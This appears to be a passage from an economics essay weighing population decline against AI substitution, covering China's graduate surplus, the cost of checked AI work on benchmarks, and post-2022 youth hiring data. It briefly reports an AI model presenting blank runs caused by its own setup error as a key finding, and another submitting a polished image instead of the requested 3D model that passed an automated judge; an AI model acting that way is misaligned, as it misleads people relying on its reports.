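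Much of the mismatch goes back to the government's decision in 1999 to expand higher education rapidly. Shi Li, John Whalley and Chunbing Xing (2014) compared population surveys from 2000 and 2005 and found that the expansion had sharply increased unemployment among graduates. Demand for graduates then weakened too, as from 2021 a government campaign closed much of the private tutoring industry and a property slump reduced hiring by developers and the firms that served them. Many graduates now prefer to wait for a secure post. More than 3.4 million people qualified to sit the national civil service examination for 2025, to compete for about 39,700 jobs.

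Skill still matters to Chinese growth. In a study of 289 Chinese cities that Shin summarises, Gu, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that skills and the supply of workers reinforced each other, with skills contributing more. They measured skill by the tasks people do at work.

Both findings can be true, because in a measure based on tasks, a degree adds to a city's skills only if its holder gets a job that uses them. A graduate who delivers meals counts as highly educated in a census but as a courier in the task-based measure. If skill and labour supply do reinforce each other, a shrinking workforce would also make each skilled worker somewhat less productive, which is the opposite of what the scarcity argument predicts. The result comes from a period of rapid growth and mass migration to cities, so the relationship may weaken as China ages.

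So China has paid to develop talent that it does not use. Training more graduates would probably add to the surplus unless employers also created jobs for them. Better technical education, or an easier path from university into skilled trades, would better fit the current shortage.

### What countries borrow from one another

Each of these countries could draw on the rest of the world during its decline. Software, medicines and machines invented abroad helped Japan keep raising its output per hour, and its firms could sell to countries that were still growing. When Japanese factory workers became expensive, companies could import the goods or build their next factory in China or Vietnam. That held down pay in Japan for a reason unrelated to how scarce people are worldwide.

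An ageing country with more savings than its own shrinking workforce can use will also invest some of them in younger countries, where the money equips local workers. Fernández-Villaverde and colleagues treat each economy separately and take technological progress as given. Their results therefore show how well Japan used the technology available to it, but not how quickly technology would have improved if every country had aged like Japan.

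The foreign research that Japan relied on comes largely from countries that are now ageing too. China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany accounted for 93 percent of the world's patent applications filed by residents in their own countries in 2020, and Kenny calculates that together they will have 184 million fewer people aged 20 to 64 in 2050 than in 2020. Patent counts exaggerate the concentration because China files many minor patents. Japan could shrink while the number of researchers elsewhere kept growing, but the main research countries will be much less able to rely on such growth if they shrink together.

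## Tests of what people and machines cost for the same work

The models of machine substitution had to assume a replacement cost for each skill. Since 2025, several groups have measured parts of this cost by giving AI systems work that people do for a living.

A fair comparison uses the same task and the same standard, and counts failed attempts as well as checking. If an employer keeps trying until a result passes, the machine's cost is:

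cost per accepted result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

If an attempt costs $5 in computing, a person's check costs $20 and 80 percent of attempts succeed, each accepted result costs $31.25, of which $25 pays for the person's time. Free computing would lower the cost to $25, while halving the checking time would lower it to $18.75.

The formula assumes that the checker catches every error. If the checker misses one bad result in ten, the employer accepts 80 good results and 2 bad ones out of 100 attempts. If each bad one does $1,000 of damage, the true cost rises to about $55 per accepted result.

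The formula also assumes that a second attempt may succeed where the first failed. But there are some jobs a given machine can't do, and the employer then has to hire a person. If the person charges $60, trying the machine first costs $25 plus a one-in-five chance of paying the $60, or $37 on average. The machine is still worth trying exactly when the formula gives less than the person's price, but the saving is smaller.

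People make mistakes too, and managers spend time reviewing their work, so comparing a machine's full cost with a person's wage alone would be unfair.

The $5 attempt is realistic. AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 at $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written (Info-Tech Research Group, 2026). Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5.2 in November at $8 and $40 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). A job in which Astra reads 300,000 tokens and writes 50,000 costs $5.50.

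Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than that of any earlier transformative technology. The newest models are still expensive by comparison, and Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, write that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. But the price of the model often matters little when a person has to check the result. Shrout (2026), reporting a test of business tasks in *Claude Fable 5.1 on Signal65 PINNACLE*, calls $2.46 per correct task expensive, but that amount would buy only a few minutes of an accountant's time.

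OpenAI reports that Astra completed 72.6 percent of a set of office tasks on a computer at roughly 40 minutes per task, while an earlier model completed 65.7 percent at roughly 75 minutes. Dividing the time per task by the success rate gives about 55 minutes of machine time per success for Astra and 114 for the earlier model.

### Physics calculations and mathematical proofs

The strongest evidence for cheap expert work comes from theoretical physics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists in subjects ranging from fluid flow to black holes. One is to find how fast axions, which are hypothetical particles, turn into light inside a solid. A world expert could solve a typical problem in about a day or less, while experts in neighbouring specialties would need much longer. Each answer is one or more numbers, easy to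 check and very hard to guess.

Astra, which could search the web and run its own programs, got 49 of the 50 right for $116.28 in total. The researchers first marked several more of its answers wrong, but then found that the errors were in the experts' solutions. Without web access, Astra solved 46.

The table divides each system's total bill by its correct answers, then adds an invented $20 check for every answer.

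| System | Correct answers | Cost per correct answer | With a $20 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | $2.37 | $23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | $5.23 | $27 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | $2.79 | $32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27 of 50 | $1.39 | $38 |

DeepSeek's model goes from cheapest to most expensive once the cost of people's checking time is included, because they spend almost half that time on wrong answers. When experts are scarce, employers should therefore prefer a reliable machine even if it costs several times as much to run.

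A physicist doing new research has no answer key, so checking an answer would cost more than $20. If an expert's time costs $50 an hour and a check takes two hours, a correct answer from Astra costs about $104, compared with $400 for the expert's full day. The check would have to take almost the whole day to eliminate the saving.

Chandra and colleagues ran each system only once, so the scores could be off by a few points, and some of the experts had used AI to help solve their own problems, but neither point could close a gap of this size. The more serious limit is that these were "turn-the-crank" problems, which extend a known result with known methods. Larger jobs cost more. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of physics research from start to finish, Astra's attempts at its highest setting cost $26.91 on average, and one in twenty cost more than $90. The cost per success is higher, but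 the average attempt still costs less than an hour of the expert's time.

AI systems have begun to do mathematical work that nobody could have bought from a person at any price. Chandra and colleagues list the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar prize question about the equations of fluid flow, among the open problems that AI agents have solved. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error caused the withdrawals.

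The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026). So it made progress on about 9 percent of them, and the cost of each success includes about eleven attempts. If a mathematician charged $500 to check each attempt, checking alone would cost more than $5,000 per success. But the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics, found that about 45 percent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can verify. A person still has to confirm that the code states the intended problem, but this usually takes much less time than following a long proof.

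When a computer can check the results, an AI system can be cheap to use even if most of its attempts fail. This matters for the value of exceptional people, because proving hard theorems was one of the clearest examples of work that only a few people in each generation could do. The Olympiad medallists whom poverty kept out of mathematics would now compete with AI systems at proving theorems, though perhaps not at choosing which theorems are worth proving.

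### Freelance projects

Computers can't check most paid work the way they can check a proof. The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety developed with the company Scale AI, tests AI systems on projects that clients had paid freelancers to do, such as redesigning an engagement ring or drawing a floor plan. Human judges compare the machine's work with the freelancer's and count the projects where the machine's work is at least as good. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, says the test has 240 projects worth more than $144,000 in total, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work and an average of 28.9. The freelancers earned about $600 per project on average, or $21 an hour.

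In October 2025, the best system completed 2.5 percent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8 percent for Claude Fable 5, tested in mid-2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 41.3 percent for Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5.

That rise probably made the machine cheaper than a freelancer. The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 on each project. If it spent the full amount, each acceptable project would cost about $950 at a 15.8 percent success rate and about $363 at 41.3 percent, compared with $600 for the freelancer.

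A client also has to check the work and hire a freelancer whenever the machine fails. If checking costs $40, the average project costs about $540 instead of $600, a saving of only 10 percent. If checking cost more than about $98, or nearly five hours of a freelancer's time, it would be cheaper to hire the freelancer from the start. These figures apply if the projects a machine can do are worth as much as the others. If the machine succeeds mostly on cheaper projects, the saving shrinks or disappears.

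Another AI system cannot yet take over the checking. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older models, but it passed too much work from newer ones. It accepted 17.9 percent of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while people accepted 6.25 percent. In one project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom made with an image generator, but the three-dimensional model the client had asked for was crude and shapeless. A judge had to open the 3D file in the right software to notice.

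### How long a task a machine can finish

The research organisation METR measures AI progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Researchers estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve that predicts a system's chance of success from that time. The system's time horizon is the task length at which that chance drops to one half.

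That horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. On coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

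When a machine succeeds at a task half the time, the cost of each success depends on how its work is checked. For example, a 27-hour task might cost $2,700 if a programmer did it, and $100 for each attempt by a machine. If automatic tests can show whether the program works, each success costs $200 on average. If a programmer must spend five hours at $100 an hour reading each attempt, the average rises to $1,200.

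The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10 percent. But a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the machines. Extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If anything, this makes the recent progress look more impressive than the earlier progress.

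The length of task that AI can complete on tests does not carry over directly to office work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared task lengths estimated from METR's chart with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal AI use. At a success rate of 80 percent, the chart-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough because the companies' work is messier than a test and they may define a task differently. Even so, a 41-fold gap is much larger than errors in METR's human times could explain.

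Outside software, too, the time a project takes a person is a poor guide to how hard it is for AI. On the Remote Labor Index, success did not fall as projects got longer. Current systems finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, yet they fail at transcribing music, which a skilled person can do quickly. A student therefore cannot protect a career simply by choosing work that takes a long time.

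### Judging what matters

The best evidence that people are still worth their cost comes from tests with no single right answer. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes how Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. For each task, Epoch listed what it would expect of an employee and counted how many of those requirements each model met. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported in October that the two best models, Fable 5.1 and Astra, met 65 percent of the requirements on average, but Epoch could hand over a task only if a model met all of them.

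Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six newer models Epoch tested in November met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent, and Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher. Two Claude models met the standard of an outside contractor in analysing a data centre.

The models failed in similar ways. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. When asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included so much information that it obscured the point. In the November round, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and struggled to identify the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which makes them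 poor at checking their own work.

Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR found a similar weakness. Its staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers improve models largely by rewarding them for results that a computer can check, which leaves out whether a research question is worth asking. In physics, Chandra and colleagues had the impression that AI agents lacked "taste" in problems and dwelt on details that people would find dull. The agents were also poor at replacing a problem that had proved too hard with an easier one that was equally interesting.

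A machine's draft that scores 82 percent may save less than 82 percent of the work of writing a report. Suppose an analyst needs ten hours to write the report alone, or two hours to check the draft and three to repair it. The draft then saves half the analyst's time. But if the mistake is in the design of the experiment, as with the blank answers, the analyst has to start again and has lost the two hours spent checking. The analyst's judgement is then worth a great deal, even though the machine did most of the writing.

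Epoch is one small organisation with demanding standards, so other employers may accept work that it would reject. It also removed a chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Removing tasks that machines have learned to do makes the test overstate how much people are needed. Between October and November, the best average score rose from 65 to 82 percent. If the two rounds are comparable, the machines' judgement is also improving quickly, though from a lower level than their calculation.

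### Who gains when people work with AI

So far, most people work with AI instead of competing against it directly. In *Generative AI at Work*, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer gave different groups access at different times to an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats. Workers with access resolved about 15 percent more problems per hour. The least skilled and least experienced improved by around 30 percent, while the best worked slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

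If a weak worker resolved two problems an hour and a strong one three, a 30 percent gain for the weak worker would cut the strong worker's lead from 50 percent to about 15 percent. The assistant was trained partly on the best workers' conversations, so using it spread their methods to everyone else. This made the best workers' skill more valuable to the company but also made them easier to replace, and they usually received nothing for their methods.

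Two experiments with other professionals also found that the gap between weaker and stronger workers narrowed. Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) assigned writing tasks to 453 professionals and gave some of them ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time and produced better work, and the differences between workers shrank. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) tested 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited the AI, it raised the quality of work by 43 percent among the weaker half and 17 percent among the stronger half. On a task chosen so that the AI would tend to get it wrong, consultants who used AI were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer.

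In Kenya the gap widened. Nicholas Otis and colleagues (2024) gave small-business owners an AI adviser on their phones. Owners who had already been doing well improved their results by about 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. In a support chat, the assistant's suggestion usually answers the customer's question. A business owner receives many plausible suggestions and must choose which to follow, and the better owners probably chose better. (A widely reported preprint from 2024 claimed that AI helped the best materials scientists most, but the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where its author had studied, later said it had no confidence in the data.)

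The results for expert programmers have changed with the technology. In early 2025, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 tasks by 16 experienced developers. They took 19 percent longer with AI, though they believed it had made them faster. In a follow-up that METR described in February 2026, developers from the original group took about 18 percent less time with AI, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Many developers also withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, so the experiment probably missed some of the benefit.

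Freelance hiring provides more recent but less direct evidence. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 49,610 freelancers on Upwork between 2021 and early 2026. In the work most exposed to AI, freelancers' profiles, education, job history and client ratings together became about 7.8 percent less useful for predicting who got hired, while their requested hourly rate became more useful. This is consistent with a narrowing gap between better and ordinary freelancers, since clients have less reason to pay for a better one if AI makes the ordinary ones good enough. But AI can also make anyone's profile look better, so clients may have stopped trusting this information while still caring as much about skill.

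These findings suggest that AI narrows the gap when it supplies the skill, and widens it when people have to decide what to do with its output. The widening could become very large as machines do more of the work. Suppose one researcher picks a worthwhile question three times in ten and another six times in ten. If each can complete one project a year, the better researcher produces 0.3 more good projects a year. If AI lets each complete ten, the difference grows to three, even though neither researcher's judgement has changed. This supports Andreessen's view that AI multiplies skill, but only until a machine can choose questions as well as the better researcher does.

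Learning to judge also takes practice, and AI can remove some of that practice. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, half of them with an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they averaged 50 percent in a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for the others. Chandra and colleagues warn that some of their physics problems would until recently have made good first projects for young researchers, who can no longer claim the answers as original results. If beginners lose that training, fewer people will be able to check what the machines produce, and checking is already the largest cost in many of these comparisons.

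## Pay and hiring since AI came into wide use

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so economists usually compare the labour market before and after that month. If trained workers are already getting scarcer, employers should be eager to hire and offering more for intellectual work, and few graduates should be unemployed. If AI is replacing people, pay and hiring should both fall. Hiring can also fall in a shortage because employers can't find workers, so pay and unemployment figures are needed to tell the two explanations apart.

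### Young workers on American payrolls

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how far a language model could help with or take over their tasks. Bookkeepers and receptionists are among the more exposed to AI, and construction workers among the less exposed.

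Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed occupations at the start, there were 89 at the end. Had these occupations kept pace with the others, there would have been 110, so the study's headline figure is a 19 percent shortfall. Nearly half of that gap comes from growth in the other occupations, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of the jobs disappeared.

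Older workers had no such gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed groups grew by about 10 percent. Total employment grew by 4 percent in the most exposed group and 6 percent in the whole sample. Firms hired fewer young people but did not dismiss more of them, and young people who already had jobs left them less often than before.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested whether AI's effect on employment depends on how people use it, using Anthropic's records of what people ask its model Claude to do. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where users hand whole tasks to Claude. Where users mostly work through a task with its help, young people's employment did not fall in the same way, and that of workers over 40 grew slightly faster. One possible reason is that beginners bring mainly what they learned from books and courses, which a language model has learned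 too, while experienced workers also know things that nobody has written down.

Real starting salaries for young workers show no clear relation to AI exposure, and base pay for people who stayed in exposed jobs grew only slightly more slowly than in other jobs. The data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in these well-paid occupations. Employers rarely cut salaries, so a firm with a fixed pay scale may instead hire fewer beginners when a machine can do their work more cheaply. A low replacement cost can therefore keep people out of jobs years before it lowers average pay.

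### Other causes of the American gap

The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and Fortune (2026) reports that economists at Google blamed those rises for the fall in young people's employment. Higher rates do discourage hiring, but they hurt construction most, where AI exposure is low, so they should have narrowed the gap between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. When the Stanford team allowed for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, that gap stayed at about 18 percentage points. Their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mainly reflects industries that make goods, so it may understate the effect of interest rates on office work.

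Earlier over-hiring explains more of the longer decline. During the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points, lost by November 2022, only reversed the boom. The other 17 took relative employment well below its 2018 and 2019 level, which a correction alone would not do. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference.

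Education is much harder to rule out. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap to about 9 points, which is only weakly significant. Exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, and no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so the data can barely separate the effect of AI exposure from that of education. If AI replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. But the unadjusted figure includes any harm to young graduates from other causes, such as poor teaching during the pandemic.

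The gap is much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, where it was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. The gap may have grown in the national data since 2024 too, but the headline figure probably exaggerates what has happened to young Americans in general.

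Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) tested this more directly by comparing employers, using the résumés of 62 million American workers at 285,000 firms. They counted a firm as adopting AI if it advertised for people to introduce it. After adoption, junior employment fell sharply compared with other firms, again through slower hiring, while senior employment barely changed. These firms may have been reorganising anyway, so the comparison cannot prove that AI was the cause. Together, the two studies make it likely that AI has reduced entry-level hiring at many large American employers, though the size of the reduction is still very uncertain.

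### France and Canada

French records cover both hires and departures, so researchers can see how hiring can fall without a fall in the number of workers. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France article of October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues examined permanent contracts between January 2019 and March 2026. From November 2022 to March 2026, hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3 percent in the occupations most exposed to AI and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The gap shrinks with age. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that exposed occupations, which include translators and journalists, hire about 75,000 fewer young people a year.

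Departures fell too, by 23 percent in the most exposed occupations and 6 percent in the least exposed. If a firm with a staff of 1,000 used to hire 200 young people a year into exposed jobs and lose 200, it would now hire 144 and lose 154, so its staff would shrink by only 1 percent. This helps explain why total employment at firms that use AI intensively does not differ clearly from that at other firms.

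It also does not establish the cause. When fewer people leave their jobs, fewer posts fall vacant, and firms hire less even if they want as many workers as before. Workers may stay where they are because they fear that AI has made it harder to find another job, or because they are worried about the economy. Either way, a French graduate looking for a first permanent job has fewer openings.

In Canada, by contrast, a Statistics Canada study published at the end of October 2026 found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased departures (CityNews Toronto, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, 2026). Between 2022 and 2026, the hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4 to 3.3 percent in jobs with little exposure to AI, but only from 3.2 to 3 percent in jobs that AI could more easily take over. In jobs that involve a lot of programming,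 the hiring rate fell from 2.5 to 1.9 percent. It had been above 5 percent around 2020 and 2021, so firms may simply have hired too many programmers then.

This result is more compatible with the American one than it seems, because it covers a much wider age group. Royer and Tapp (2026) found in *The Weakest Link* that the weakness in Canada's youth labour market since early 2023 was concentrated among teenagers, whose unemployment rate passed 20 percent by the middle of 2026. Teenagers mostly work in shops and restaurants, where AI does little, so their troubles lower the hiring rate in less exposed jobs and can hide a problem among graduates in their twenties. The Bank of Canada looked at unemployed people instead. It found that those from highly exposed occupations had more difficulty finding work than before, relative to others, while the rate at which people lost or left jobs stayed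 about equal. Because it measured the change from 2019, part of that change may have come before ChatGPT.

### Graduates' pay and unemployment

The pay advantage of college graduates in the US changed little between 2022 and 2024. It should have begun to fall if AI were already making educated workers cheaper to hire, or to rise if scarcity were making them more expensive. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, full-time workers aged 25 and over with a bachelor's degree earned a median of $1,432 a week in 2022, compared with $853 for those who had only finished high school. In 2024 the figures were $1,543 and $930. The premium slipped from 68 to 66 percent, a change too small to mean anything. Unemployment among these college graduates rose from 2.2 to 2.5 percent but was still far below the rate for high school graduates.

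Recent college graduates are doing worse. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York put unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 27 at about 5.7 percent at the end of 2025, when the rate for all workers was a little over 4 percent. Recent graduates used to have lower unemployment than the workforce as a whole, but lost that advantage before the pandemic. Alexander Cline and Barış Kaymak (2025), of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, found that young graduates' advantage over high school graduates in finding a job had been shrinking since about 2000. Because this trend began well before AI came into wide use, it suggests that part of the Stanford gap may reflect a long decline in demand for new graduates, which AI may be speeding up.

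These pay and hiring figures show no sign of a general shortage of educated people. A shortage would have raised their pay premium and made first jobs easier to find. Slower growth in the number of young graduates raised their pay in the United States in the past, so a large effect of this kind would be visible.

### The price of an AI researcher

A few people working in AI have been offered extraordinarily high pay. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. The *New York Times* reported that Meta agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, about $250 million over four years. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that Meta offered another researcher, Andrew Tulloch, a package that might have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, though Meta disputed that account.

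These sums are less surprising when compared with Meta's spending on equipment, which was about $70 billion in 2025. Deitke's reported pay of $62.5 million a year is less than 0.1 percent of that amount. A researcher who finds a way to get even 0.1 percent more out of the equipment has earned back that pay. A good idea about how to use equipment is worth more to a company that owns more of it, which is consistent with Andreessen's claim that AI multiplies skill.

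Meta's offers reflect a shortage of one skill in one industry. The company wanted people with experience of building the most advanced AI models. Few have it, mainly because people can only learn the work at a company with enormous amounts of compute. If rare talent in general had become more valuable, outstanding biologists and historians would be getting big pay rises too. Many of them work in American universities, where average faculty pay in 2024–25 was still lower after inflation than before the pandemic, according to the American Association of University Professors. Even within computing, the offers went to a handful of people while Canadian firms were hiring fewer programmers. The shortage began while the world's supply of computer scientists was growing, so it has nothing to do with falling births, and it should ease as more people learn the work or AI becomes able to do it.

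High pay is also a poor measure of what these researchers are worth to everyone else. A company that hires from a competitor gains a skilled person, learns something about the competitor's methods and slows the competitor down. Slowing the competitor is worth money to the company but nothing to society. Pay may also understate the researchers' value, because a new method may spread far beyond the firm that paid for it. The offers therefore show that some people can still earn very high pay now that AI is widely used, but not that society should expect similar returns from training talented people in other fields.

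### Scientists with too many hypotheses

So far, AI has mainly changed how most researchers spend their time. Codreanu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for *AI in Science*, a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. On average, the scientists thought AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones such as testing and checking.

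An example with invented figures shows how AI can save scientists time while their backlog of untested hypotheses grows faster. A team thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests eight, with each person spending 20 hours a week on testing. AI doubles the number of hypotheses to twenty and saves each person seven hours a week. If everyone spends all the saved time on testing, the team tests about eleven a month, a third more than before, but its backlog grows by nine a month instead of two.

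This team would get more results by adding someone who can run experiments, because another person with ideas would only lengthen the queue of hypotheses waiting to be tested. Someone who can tell which hypotheses deserve a test also becomes more useful, because the team now tests about half of them, down from four in five. This is the weak-link argument applied to a laboratory, and it suggests that the most valuable scientific talent may shift from people who are quick with theories to people who are skilled at running experiments and have good judgement.

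The survey has limits. The programmers in METR's early experiment also thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, and Google sells AI to scientists. A longer backlog may only mean that scientists now write down ideas they would once have dropped. The survey also did not show that testers' pay had risen. Hiring more people may not shorten the backlog where experiments depend on expensive instruments or on patients for a trial.

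### Why these years cannot settle the question

Most employers are still learning to use AI. In a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms in early 2026, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67 percent of French firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI, but only 31 percent of those users had seen productivity gains. The firms with gains therefore make up about a fifth of firms of that size. To produce the 21-point gap in young people's hiring on their own, they would have had to stop hiring young people into exposed jobs almost completely. This estimate is rough because large firms use AI more and hire more people. Some firms may also be holding back on hiring because of what they expect AI to do soon, and firms expect it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years. Even so, AI is unlikely to explain the whole French gap.

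Limited adoption also makes a small effect today a poor guide to the effect of wider use. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because too little time has passed and firms' use of AI is still modest. Firms that have bought a chatbot may take years to reorganise their work around it, and the systems they tried in 2023 could do far less than those on sale now.

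The scarcity argument has been tested even less. Slightly more people were born in the US in the years that produced the 22-to-25-year-olds of 2026 than in the years that produced those of 2022. American births kept rising until 2007, so the number of native-born people reaching 22 should peak around 2029. The young workers in the payroll data were becoming more plentiful, so their difficulties cannot show what employers would pay if they were becoming scarce.

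Even a real decline in the relative supply of graduates would barely show in pay over so short a time. If graduates had become scarcer relative to other workers by 0.5 percent a year since November 2022, they would have been about 1.8 percent scarcer by the middle of 2026. With an elasticity of substitution of 1.5, their pay would have risen by 1.2 percent relative to that of high school graduates, from 1.66 times as much to 1.68 times. The American ratio fell by that amount between 2022 and 2024, and nobody treated the fall as a turning point.

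The fall in hiring could create a shortage of experienced workers before population decline does, because people who cannot get a first job as an analyst do not become experienced analysts. If 19 percent of a generation's beginners never enter an occupation, those who do could later earn about 4 percent more than they otherwise would. This estimate assumes that workers of different ages replace one another as imperfectly as in the earlier example of young American graduates. The premium would exist because employers had left the other beginners' talent unused, and it would last only if AI could not do the experienced workers' jobs by then.

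## Forecasts and the question of timing

The order in which capable AI and a shortage of trained people arrive matters most to those who have not begun training. A child born in 2026 who finishes a doctorate at 28 will start research in about 2054. The notable scientists in the study Kenny cites made their main contributions at 39 on average, an age this child will reach in 2065. World population will then be fairly near its peak, whichever of the disputed dates for the peak is right.

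The people who run AI laboratories expect machines to reach this point much sooner. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with human-level ability across the whole range of thinking. He would test such a system by teaching it only what was known in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

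Another DeepMind co-founder, Shane Legg, puts the chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028 at 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). He uses the term for a system that can do the mental work of an ordinary person, which would not be enough to replace a good physicist. Some experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026).

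The gap between these dates and a research career depends on how old the student is now.

| Age in 2026 | Finishes a doctorate at 28 | Years after Hassabis's later date, 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | 2032 | 3 |
| 10 | 2044 | 15 |
| Newborn | 2054 | 25 |

The newborn would graduate first only if AGI took 28 years to arrive, not the three that Hassabis forecasts. But a machine that can do research must also become cheap and reach laboratories. Jones, quoted in Conversable Economist, observes that the computing power on a desk is now roughly 100 million times that of the best computers of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person kept growing at about 2 percent a year. If AGI took 25 years to spread, it would become common just as the newborn graduated. Laboratories will probably adopt it sooner than most industries, since nearly half of the scientists in Codreanu and colleagues' survey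 already use AI every day.

### How past forecasts turned out

Demographers have a good record of forecasting total population. In 1958 the United Nations projected 6.28 billion people for 2000, which was within 3 percent of the true figure, partly because errors for different countries cancelled out. Forecasts of the effects of population growth were much worse. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. World population has more than doubled since then without famine on that scale. Fertility is now below replacement in India, the setting of the crowded scene that opens Ehrlich's book.

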